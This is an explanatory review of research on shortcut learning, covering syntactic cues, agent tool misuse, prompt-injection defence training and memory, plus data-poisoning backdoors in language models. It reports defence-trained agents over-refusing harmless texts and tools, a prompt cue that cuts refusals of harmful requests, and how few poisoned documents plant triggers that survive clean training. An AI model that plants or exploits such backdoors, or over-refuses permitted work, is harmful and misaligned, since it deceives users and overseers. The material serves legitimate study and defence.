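In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a cue that few people would notice, the **syntactic template**. This is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun. They took facts from Wikipedia that link two things, such as a place and its country, and gave each kind of fact its own template. The wording was deliberately vague, as in a sentence saying that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The template therefore predicted the kind of answer but had no bearing on which answer was true.

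They trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 such sentences. Then they tested each model on facts in their usual template and in a template used for another kind of fact. The two wordings mean roughly the same, so a model that relies on meaning should do about equally well on both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the models that were already instruction-tuned.

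| Parameters | Usual template | Other template | Paraphrase of usual template | Paraphrase of other template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93 | 42 | 53 | 44 |
| 7 billion | 92 | 51 | 75 | 63 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 40 | 84 | 50 |

The largest model lost 54 points when the template changed, slightly more than the smallest. It performed much better than the smallest on paraphrases of the usual template, which is some evidence that size helps. But it lost 34 points between the two kinds of paraphrase, while the smallest lost 9.

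When the template stayed the same, replacing words with their opposites barely changed accuracy, which was still 90 to 93%. Replacing them with random words of the right parts of speech lowered it to between 13 and 24%. So the models relied on more than parts of speech, and the sentence still had to read like a normal one. Shaib and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but that kind of answer was the exception in this experiment.

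Shaib and colleagues also tested models as released, including GPT-4o. They did not control the training data, so they sorted the prompts for each question by whether the model had answered correctly, then replaced words in them with synonyms. On a tweet sentiment task, GPT-4o was right on 69% of the reworded prompts it had originally answered correctly and 36% of the others. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 100% and 44%. These gaps are weaker evidence than the training experiment because a prompt that fails will often fail again after a small change of wording, whatever the reason. The researchers also call their results on closed models speculative because they cannot confirm what those models trained on. Llama-4-Maverick, the newest model they tested, lost only 3 points on an NLI task, which they attribute to memorized associations.

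The cue can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 such requests. When Shaib and colleagues put an instruction typical of step-by-step reasoning tasks before the requests, it refused 2.5%. But the effect depended heavily on the instruction. With instructions typical of maths tasks, the refusal rate rose in eight of ten variants.

### Newer models and reasoning

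None of those models was a **reasoning model**, one trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested several reasoning models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on yes/no questions about cause and effect generated by a program called CLadder. A typical question describes which things influence which, gives a few probabilities, and asks whether some action would make an outcome more likely. The intended solution is to use the causal structure to choose a formula, then calculate the answer.

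Many of the questions can be answered with a shortcut. For one common type, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" nearly always gives the right answer. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on such surface features, and it reached 87% overall.

To test whether language models can also answer without the causal structure, the researchers deleted it from the questions, along with the background conditions. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the researchers deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Small details could matter a great deal. On one question, GPT-5.2 was always right until they removed the word "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong.

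The deletions show that a model can score well on CLadder without the structure, but not that it ignores the structure when given it. Without the structure, a model can still guess yes or no by comparing the two numbers, and on CLadder that guess is usually right. HANS is a stronger test because the shortcut and the correct answer disagree.

A comparison by question type suggests that the newest models do more than the random forest does. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

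| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 65.6 | 93.2 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 73.1 | 69.7 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 72.2 | 93.4 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 84.4 | 93.5 |

Deterministic counterfactual questions ask what would have happened under a different condition when causes completely determine their effects. The surface features don't help answer these questions, yet GPT-5.6 Sol gets 93.4% of them right when it reasons. The answer to a collider question, by contrast, depends only on whether the question contains "not". A model that had learned CLadder's patterns as thoroughly as the random forest should therefore get every collider question right, but GPT-5.6 Sol misses almost a third.

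Clarke and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with reasoning on questions from CLadder's original release whose causal links contradict common sense. A model that relied on familiar associations should do worse on these questions, but GPT-5.5 scored 95.2% on them and 94.7% on the newly generated set. They also cite a 2025 study by Maasch and colleagues in which OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was the only model whose accuracy held up as causal problems became more complex.

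Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions, which have been public since 2023. Four open models that had probably seen few or none of these questions scored between 52 and 64%. After training on 2,000 of them, all four exceeded 80%, and after 16,000, all exceeded 94%. A large model could therefore have learned subtler patterns than the random forest's, and the table doesn't rule this out.

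The paper's last argument is that the skill does not transfer. On CounterBench, a similar set of questions from another group, every commercial model scored between 48.6 and 52.2%, while the random forest, which had trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. It would be surprising if models as different as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning could do no better than a coin toss. The models were asked for one-word answers, which may partly explain their low scores.

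Reasoning greatly raises accuracy on CLadder, including on questions where the known surface features do not help. It is less clear whether reasoning makes models rely less on cues in general. Testing that would require the same model to answer, with and without reasoning, questions like those in HANS, where a known cue points to the wrong answer.

### Agents that call a tool because of a cue

An **agent** is a language model that works in a loop and can call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Developers often train agents by **reinforcement learning**, in which the model tries different actions and training makes the ones that led to a reward more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an unnecessary tool call doesn't reduce it.

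In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent learns under such a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model well behind the best of late 2026, on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running code helps. In each training run, they added one cue, such as a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, to all the factual questions. They then gave the agent new maths problems, each with and without the tag.

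On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the rate of web searches was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. On the harder DeepMath problems, it was 22.6% with the tag and 2.7% without it. An agent trained without the tag hardly reacted to it (1.5% and 0.1% on GSM8K), so the difference came from training, not from the tag's appearance.

The needless searches did not always affect the answers. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web index tag and 84.4% without it, so a test of final answers would have given little sign of a problem. Another cue, an instruction to put the final answer between two markers, did more damage. After the agent was trained with this instruction on the factual questions, its accuracy on GSM8K was 81.6% with the instruction and 93.4% without it.

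The reverse experiment did not produce a shortcut. Yang, Zhang and colleagues added code-like cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to all the maths problems, but the agent did not run noticeably more code when it saw these cues on factual questions. They think this is because the agent did not get better at maths during training. Its accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45 and 50%, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%. On this account, the agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well.

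The meaning of the cue matters too. Putting the code-like cues on the factual questions, which the agent did learn, raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points.

If competence does make these shortcuts possible, more capable agents could be more prone to them. But the evidence that it does comes from comparing two tasks that differ in many other ways, with one training run per condition. The researchers also report a threshold for the answer-marker cue. Its effect on DeepMath was 21.7 points when the cue appeared only on factual questions, 11.7 points when 80% of its appearances were on factual questions, and zero at 70%. The theory of statistical skew, from Nagarajan and colleagues, suggests a gradual decline instead, and single runs are too noisy to decide between the two.

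### Training against injected instructions

Attackers can hide instructions in the web pages, emails and files that agents read, which is called **prompt injection**. One defence is to train the model further on harmless and malicious examples so that it ignores or refuses the malicious ones. If certain words occur mainly in the malicious examples, the model can learn to react to those words.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) looked for this shortcut in two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, after training them with two published defences, StruQ and SecAlign. They collected harmless technical texts containing words that also occur in attacks, such as advice on how to bypass certificate checks while developing software. The original Llama refused none of these texts, but it refused 70.5% after StruQ training and 24.6% after SecAlign training.

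Real attacks also got through more easily. Li and Zhao wrote 289 attacks that avoided the usual wording, and the share that Llama refused fell from 82.7% to 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. The models refused harmless texts with suspicious words and missed attacks without them, as one would expect if they were matching keywords. A stricter test would use pairs of texts that differ only in the suspicious word, as the test with the web index tag did.

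The defences also damaged the agents' basic abilities. On 97 harmless tasks, the original models produced a valid first action about 97% of the time. Models trained with StruQ did so about 23% of the time, mostly because their output was malformed, and those trained with SecAlign about 53%, because they refused to use their tools. Li and Zhao also attribute this to shortcut learning, but the evidence here is weaker. The agent has not yet read any outside text at the first step, so a suspicious phrase in such text cannot have caused the failure. The training may simply have damaged the models' ability to use tools.

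The effect on task completion varied a lot. Llama with StruQ still finished 80.4% of the tasks, compared with 86.6% for the original model, so it usually recovered from a bad start. Mistral with SecAlign finished 1.0%, compared with 50.5% for the original model.

However, defence training can leave an agent's competence largely intact, even in a small model. After training with Meta SecAlign, a version of the defence that marks outside content with a separate input role, Llama-3.1-8B finished 85.6% of the tasks, and 94.8% of its first actions were valid. It refused almost no harmless texts. Li and Zhao compare its task results with those of the older Llama-3-8B, so the match is not exact.

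### Misleading patterns in an agent's memory

Many agents keep records of past tasks and look up the relevant ones later. A correlation in these records can mislead an agent even if its weights never change. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of a household agent whose task is to heat something. The agent retrieves records that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is also the correct action. The two are correlated because both depend on the task, so an agent that goes to the microwave whenever a record mentions one is using a spurious feature.

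The study tested four memory systems with three models: Llama-4-Maverick, Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2. It measured the models' accuracy on ordinary tasks and how often their reasoning followed misleading patterns in tasks designed to contain them. With memory, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on household tasks rose from 51.9% to between 63.7% and 86.2%, depending on the system. But its rate of spurious reasoning also rose, from 7.3% to between 61.8% and 77.4%, for patterns whose common cause was missing from the records, such as a preference that the user never stated. AriGraph, the most accurate of the four systems on the household tasks, also had the highest rate of spurious reasoning.

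*The Trap of Trajectory* attributes this to memory systems retrieving whatever records are associated with the current task. A misleading record can be as strongly associated with the task as a useful one. Some of the increase comes from the comparison itself, however, because an agent without memory has no misleading records to follow. Removing only the misleading records from memory would measure their effect more directly.

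A misleading record can also affect the agent's later steps. The agent acts on the record, and the memory system stores that action as a new record, which the agent may later retrieve as further evidence for the same mistake. In the experiments, accuracy fell over the steps after a single misleading retrieval and in some cases recovered only partly.

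## How few training examples can teach a network a spurious trigger?

Very few training examples can be enough to teach a network a spurious trigger, even though they affect it only through its weights, which also depend on every other example. In image classifiers with at least 50,000 training images, a conspicuous pattern had a measurable effect when only one to three of those images contained it. In language models of up to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor.

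### Seven patterns on three image datasets

The image results come from Yang and colleagues, who put the yellow square on handwritten zeros. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), with 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000. In each dataset they chose a target class, such as "zero", and added a pattern to some of its training images without changing the labels. They altered between 0 and 5,000 images, or between 0 and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and trained five networks with different random seeds for each number of altered images.

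Three of the patterns were small patches of increasing strength. Three more were random noise spread over the image, drawn once and kept fixed, with pixel values of up to 25%, 50% or 100% of the maximum. The seventh, designed for MNIST, resembled a handwritten 1, so it overlapped with the core feature of another class.

They measured the effect with the spurious score, here the share of test images on which the pattern raised the probability of the target class by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, the score was significantly higher with three altered training images than with none in all six combinations of dataset and target class. In some cases one image was enough. One image in 60,000 is 0.0017% of the training set, and three are 0.005%. The altered zeros kept their shape and correct label, so a network could have classified them all correctly without using the noise.

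Weaker patterns needed more examples. Yang and colleagues measured a pattern's strength as the square root of the summed squared changes it makes to an image's pixels. On CIFAR-10, strength ranged from 0.84 for the weakest patch to 23.2 for the strongest noise. Strength correlated with the average spurious score at 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. This fits the cows and camels example, where the network learned the background first because it was numerically larger. Yang and colleagues also suggest that networks learn dispersed patterns, such as noise, more easily than concentrated ones, such as patches. But on CIFAR-10 every noise pattern was also stronger than every patch, so the comparison does not separate the effect of dispersion from that of strength.

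The pattern resembling a one became a cue for "zero" despite its shape. On CIFAR-10, the networks learned the pattern even though training included random shifts of each image, which moved it around.

The type of network mattered more than its size. With the strongest patch, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every first-layer neuron receives every pixel, could learn the cue from fewer than 100 images. A small convolutional network needed somewhat more, and the deeper image networks, ResNets and VGG-16, hardly learned the patch at all. VGG-16 was slightly less affected by the patterns than the smallest ResNet, although it has 134 million weights and the ResNet has about 270,000. Sagawa and colleagues had found that larger networks did worse on minority examples, but the spurious features they studied were common, and the finding may not hold for rare ones.

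Of the networks Yang and colleagues tested, the MLPs were the most susceptible to the patch and the least sensitive to missing pixels. When the researchers blacked out half of the non-zero pixels in MNIST digits, the MLPs still gave the correct digit a probability of about 0.9, and the other networks gave it less. This suggests the opposite of what the researchers suspected, which was that networks whose predictions depend on a few pixels are more susceptible to small patterns.

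### Autumn, dim light and grass

Because a patch of noise is an artificial cue, Yang and colleagues also tested natural ones. They used NICO++, a collection of 55,838 photographs, each labelled with an object (one of sixty classes, such as "airplane") and a context (autumn, dim, grass, outdoor, rock or water). They removed every training image with one context, such as autumn, and then put back a few that all showed the same class, such as airplanes. After training a ResNet-50 on this set, they counted how many autumn pictures of other objects it labelled "airplane".

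They ran nine such trials with different pairs of object and context, repeating each five times. Ten images, a few hundredths of one per cent of the training set, were enough for a significant effect in five of the nine. In the trials with dim light and grass, 100 images produced a significant effect every time.

The network in these trials had already trained on ImageNet, so it could recognize many objects and scenes before training on the altered data. The set-up also favoured the shortcut, because no other training image showed the context. In an ordinary photo collection, autumn pictures of bears and bicycles would contradict the link between autumn and airplanes. The trials therefore show that networks can learn rare natural cues, but they give little evidence of how often ordinary datasets contain cues this clean.

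### Unchanged accuracy and easier membership inference

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed any of the artificial patterns. Across all the networks in the main experiment, from those trained with no altered images to those trained with thousands, accuracy on unaltered test images stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST, between 85.9% and 90.3% on Fashion-MNIST, and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10.

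Yang and colleagues then added the pattern to every test image outside the target class. The strong noise patterns lowered accuracy even in networks that had never seen them, simply because they obscure the picture. Accuracy dropped further once the training set contained about 10 to 100 altered images. For a set of 60,000, this is 0.017 to 0.17%. (The paper prints 0.001 to 0.01%, which is a slip.)

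The altered images also became easier to identify as training data. In a **membership inference attack**, an attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training set. Yang and colleagues trained a second network on similar data, so they knew which images were in its training set, and fitted a simple classifier to distinguish its outputs on those images from its outputs on others. They then applied this classifier to the network under attack. When there were few altered images, the attack was generally more accurate on them than on images overall. An attacker may therefore find it easier to tell that someone's photograph was in the training set if it contains an unusual detail.

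### A letter on a single image

Hospitals usually remove patients' names from X-ray images before using them as training data, but the software that does this can miss one. Hartley and Tsaftaris imitated this mistake in *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022) by putting a five-by-five-pixel letter "A" in the corner of a single training image.

Their test does not need the training data. It uses pictures of a different kind, for example grey photographs for a network that classifies digits, and compares the network's outputs for each picture with and without the letter. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The memorization score is

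$$M = X_u - X_r,$$

where $X_u$ is the average divergence caused by the letter and $X_r$ the average divergence caused by random patches of the same size. If $M$ is positive, the network reacts more to the letter than to an arbitrary patch.

Hartley and Tsaftaris trained an MLP on MNIST fifteen times with the letter on one randomly chosen image, and $M$ was positive in eight of those runs. $M$ was never positive in fifteen runs without the letter, so the reaction to the letter came from training, and one occurrence was enough about half the time. The networks had not overfitted in the usual sense, because Hartley and Tsaftaris kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss.

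The effects on MNIST were small. In the clearest case of a later series, the letter changed the outputs by 0.021 on average and random patches by 0.017. A 100-layer network on CIFAR-10 showed a much larger difference, up to 0.72, but only four images were tested with it. The score also measures only the size of the change in output, not its direction. A positive $M$ therefore shows that the network learned something about the letter, but not that the letter moves predictions towards the label of the image it came from, as a spurious trigger would.

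Dropout (switching off random neurons during training), data augmentation (training on shifted or otherwise altered copies) and batch normalization (rescaling the signals inside the network) are common ways to limit overfitting, but none of them prevented the effect. On CIFAR-10 the average score rose from 0.018 without any of them to 0.13 with augmentation and 1.7 with batch normalization. Hartley and Tsaftaris suggest that augmentation creates extra copies of the marked image and so strengthens the link between the letter and the label. But their averages cover only the runs with a positive score, so they don't show whether memorization became more frequent.

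### Why the first few examples have such a large effect

The following calculation is an illustration, not a model of any of these networks. Suppose a single input coordinate represents the pattern. Its value is $a$ in $k$ of the $n$ training examples and zero in the rest, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every example. Only the weight $w$ on this coordinate can change. Without this coordinate, the model's prediction falls short of the target by the same amount $r$, the **residual**, on each of the $k$ examples with the pattern.

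**Ridge regression** chooses the weight that minimizes the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda w^2$ on large weights. On average over the noise, the quantity to minimize is

$$k\,(r - wa)^2 + n\sigma^2 w^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

The first term falls as the weight grows towards $r/a$, and the other two rise. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w$, and multiplying $w$ by $a$ gives the shift in the prediction when the pattern appears in a new input:

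$$\text{shift} = r \cdot \frac{k a^2}{k a^2 + n\sigma^2 + \lambda}.$$

With no noise and no penalty, the fraction equals 1 for any $k$ above zero. One example produces the full shift, because the weight can correct the error on that example without changing any other prediction. With noise, a larger weight adds error to all $n$ examples, so the pattern has to occur often enough for the correction to outweigh the added error. The table gives the shift as a share of the residual, with no penalty. In the two rows with noise, the noise is 1% as large as the pattern ($\sigma^2 = 0.0001\,a^2$).

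| Training set | 1 example | 3 examples | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any size, no noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60,000, with noise | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.625 | 0.94 |
| 600,000, with noise | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.14 | 0.625 |

With 60,000 examples and noise, one marked example produces a seventh of the full shift. The first ten produce more than half, and the next ninety add only about another third.

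Yang and colleagues proved a similar result for a linear model with a noisy core feature and a noisy spurious feature. They describe a phase transition at zero, meaning that the model's reliance on the spurious feature rises sharply as soon as the share of examples containing it exceeds zero. In their formula, as in the ridge calculation, the rise is continuous if there is any noise, but very steep when the spurious feature is large compared with the noise. They do not claim that the analysis applies to neural networks.

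The residual $r$ also matters. If the network already recognizes a zero with a yellow square as a zero, $r$ is small, and learning the pattern would reduce the error only slightly. But $r$ is large for every image early in training, because the network has not yet learned the digits. An attacker can also keep it large by choosing a wrong label, since the core features of a cat will never predict "horse".

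### Noise, weight decay and gradient clipping

The formula suggests two ways to weaken a rare cue. A larger $\sigma^2$ corresponds to adding random noise to the inputs during training. A larger $\lambda$ corresponds to **weight decay**, which pulls all weights towards zero. In the illustration with 60,000 examples, the shift caused by ten examples falls from 0.625 to 0.06 of the residual when the noise rises from 1% to 5% of the pattern's size.

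Yang and colleagues tried both on their networks. At a suitable strength, each lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on test images with the pattern, while reducing accuracy on ordinary images only slightly. Neither completely prevented the networks from learning the cue. Noise also blurs the core features, which limits how much can be added. In their linear model, it lowered accuracy both with and without the pattern.

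They also tried **gradient clipping**, which shortens any training step whose gradient exceeds a set length. It did not reduce the spurious score without also reducing accuracy. This fits the illustration, since clipping changes how training approaches the minimum but not where the minimum is. Adam, a common training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, led to slightly higher spurious scores than plain gradient descent.

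Removing the examples after a network had learned the cue did not help. Yang and colleagues trained for another 70 passes through the data without the altered images, as many passes as in the original training. They also tried a formula that estimates what the weights would have been without those images. The spurious scores stayed about the same in both cases. Training from scratch without the altered images would work, but it requires knowing which images they are. Differential privacy, which adds enough noise during training to limit the influence of any few examples, provably prevents the problem but can greatly reduce accuracy.

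### 250 documents in a language model

Language models are far larger than the networks in these image experiments, and they train on far more data. Their first and longest phase of training, called **pretraining**, uses billions of words, mostly from the web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of this text. According to Souly and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data in 2024. For a model that trains on 260 billion **tokens** (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in those experiments. If the assumption were right, the attack would become less practical as models grow.

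In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio an earlier study had found most efficient for a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

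Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the planted response because they could test for it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger string and then several hundred random tokens.

To test each model, the researchers gave it 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the **perplexity** of its continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a value of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. It is low for ordinary text and very high for random tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text had visibly degraded.

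With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger one. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training for all sizes, after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents. This pattern was clearest with 500 documents.

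The threshold for this trigger and response lies between 100 and 250 examples. Other experiments in the same paper needed quite different numbers, so this result does not establish 250 as a general minimum.

### The same count at different rates

Training 72 models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Souly and colleagues studied other factors with Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published intermediate versions from throughout training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through pretraining and continued training it with poisoned text. This time the poisoned text was meant to make the model switch from English to German after a trigger phrase of three Latin-sounding words. Switching languages is a more specific change than producing gibberish, because the model must still write sensible text.

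Researchers varied the rate of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5% by changing both the share of poisoned examples within a batch, the set of examples used for one gradient step, and how often such a batch occurred. At the same total number of poisoned examples, attack success rates were similar across these settings. The model rarely switched language without the trigger, and phrases resembling the trigger mostly did not cause a switch.

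The model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them. In the extreme case, Souly and colleagues used batches of only poisoned text, and the attack reached a high success rate after four batches, or four gradient steps. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so this took about 4,000 poisoned examples. The result was the same whether they started from a version of the model a quarter, half or almost all the way through pretraining, so the amount of clean text it had already seen made little difference.

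**Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The data contained equal numbers of poisoned examples, which had the trigger and a harmful answer, and examples with no trigger and a refusal. The remaining examples were harmless. When the researchers increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

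The number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grew slightly with dataset size. The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results in which this number grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. By that formula, a dataset 100 times as large needs only three or four more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points.

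Experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, gave similar results. For the switch to German, success rates passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. But the number is nearly constant only if the other settings stay the same, and the size of the training steps had a large effect. With the largest steps that Souly and colleagues tried, 20 poisoned examples out of 1,000 were enough, while steps one sixteenth as large required 90.

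### Why the number hardly grows

The greater **sample efficiency** of larger models cannot fully explain why the number of poisoned documents needed barely changed. Larger models generally learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues mention as a possible reason. In their main experiment, a larger model saw the poison diluted in more clean text but may also have needed fewer examples to learn it, so the two effects could have cancelled out. Their other experiments increased the dilution without enlarging the model. They trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on three amounts of text each, the largest four times the smallest, and 250 poisoned documents worked for all three. In the fine-tuning runs, the dataset grew a hundredfold while the model stayed the same, and the number needed again barely changed.

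Another explanation, which Souly and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the response. This would explain why packing many poisoned examples into one batch is inefficient, since together they produce a single step. It also fits the finding that larger steps reduce the number of examples needed. In a realistic attack, poisoned documents are so rare that almost every one falls into a different batch. The number of documents is then nearly the same as the number of steps, so the main experiment cannot separate their effects. Souly and colleagues leave a direct test to future work.

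The ridge illustration suggests that the number of documents an attacker needs may depend on how common the trigger is in clean text, a possibility they did not test. In the formula with noise and no penalty, multiplying both $k$ and $n$ by ten leaves the shift unchanged, so the share of examples with the pattern matters. Without noise, only the number matters. The noise term stands for everything in the clean data that causes a large weight on the pattern to increase the loss. A nonsense string hardly ever occurs in ordinary documents, so clean text provides almost no evidence against the rule that gibberish follows it. If this explanation is right, an attacker would need many more documents for a trigger that is common in clean text. One could test this by adding documents in which the trigger precedes normal text and increasing their number along with the rest of the data.

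The fine-tuning experiment came closer to such a test because its data included harmful requests paired with refusals. But none of those requests contained the trigger, so they contradicted a rule of always complying but not a rule of complying when the trigger is present.

### How the backdoor fades

Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least another 1,700 steps, and the rate at which the trigger made the models switch to German fell slowly. In one run, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size took more steps than the one before.

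The speed of the decline depended on how poisoned data had been mixed into training. Three models trained with different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches all started with a trigger success rate close to 100%. One model's rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three curves, Souly and colleagues did not try to say which mixture makes the trigger last longest.

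In most of these runs, the model saw all the poisoned examples in one stretch, followed by clean text. The 72 models trained from scratch saw poisoned documents throughout training, so learning and fading happened at the same time. An attacker who posts documents on the web can't control when a model trains on them. In the Llama experiments, putting all the poisoned examples at the start left a mostly ineffective backdoor, and the success rate fell to almost zero after about 100,000 clean examples.

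Training aimed directly at the response worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced it to close to zero on Pythia. In practice, developers would not normally know which response to train against, though ordinary safety training already targets some responses an attacker might want, such as answers to harmful requests.

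### More complicated responses

Souly and colleagues tested simple responses, such as gibberish and a change of language, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters. They left open whether harder responses need more poisoned examples and whether backdoors learned in pretraining survive the full training of a real assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text. They then trained the models on only clean data, partly with reinforcement learning, to act as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The planted response was to run a command of the attacker's choice.

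With poison making up 0.1% of the text, some backdoors survived the later training. When the trigger was a rare string, the smallest model gave the planted response at least once in 32 attempts on 2.1% of the test prompts, and the largest did so on 10.5%. With a trigger made of text that could occur naturally, the largest model's rate was 92.7%. For both triggers, the rate increased with model size while the amounts of poison and clean text stayed the same. This is some evidence that larger models are more sample-efficient, although Hu and colleagues suggest that they may simply retain the association better through the later training.

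They then reduced the number of poisoned documents for the largest model and the rare string. In a single training run for each amount, the rate was 20.0% with about 500,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The backdoor was therefore very weak at 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in Souly's successful attacks. The response was more complicated than in those attacks and also had to survive the clean second stage, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. Since all the models trained on the same amount of text, it also cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this kind of response.

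The number of examples needed could also depend on the kind of harm measured. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the rate of poisoned text to perplexity on clean text in models of four sizes, and reports that sensitivity to poison depends on both model size and how far training has progressed. This general damage differs from a response to a trigger, which can be strong even when the model performs normally on clean text.

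Counting documents that contain the trigger can also miss an attack altogether. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues taught language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training text, so a search for the prompt would find nothing. They used optimization to construct other texts that push the weights toward producing that response, and these texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. Their purpose was to let the owners of a dataset prove that somebody had trained on it.

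## How does a planted backdoor differ from a shortcut learned by accident?

A gradient step changes the weights to lower the loss, no matter who put a pattern into the training data. An attacker can therefore rely on the same process that teaches a network to look for grass instead of cows. But planted triggers are usually rarer than accidental shortcuts, and models tend to react to them more strongly. The clean data also contain little or nothing that contradicts a planted trigger, whereas any photo of a cow on a beach contradicts the grass shortcut.

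### How the attack works

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, credit the first demonstration of a backdoor attack to BadNets, a 2017 paper on image classifiers by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg. Its method was similar to the coloured patch with the label "horse". In Manoj and Blum's own example, an attacker takes ordinary spam, adds an inconspicuous mark such as a special character, and labels it "not spam". A spam filter trained on these emails learns to associate the mark with that label. The attacker can then get marked spam past the filter, while its owner sees it handle normal email correctly.

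In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran eight experiments on CIFAR-10 in which they planted backdoors in a small image network. Accuracy on ordinary test images was between 86% and 87.2% in every experiment.

Accuracy on images with the trigger varied much more. When the attack altered 5% of the training images and changed their labels, accuracy fell to 12.9% and 10.7% in two experiments. A network that gave every image the target label would score 10%. When the attack only added the trigger to images that already belonged to the target class, altering the same share of images lowered accuracy to 71.7%. This fits the ridge illustration, where a wrong label keeps the residual large. Other factors also mattered, since two attacks that each changed the labels of 1.5% of the images left accuracies of 19.9% and 49.6%.

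### Planted cues as spurious correlations

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats a trigger as a new input feature that the attacker adds to the data. The trigger correlates with the target label because of how the data was sampled, in the same way that a photographer's signature on pictures of water birds correlates with the "water bird" label.

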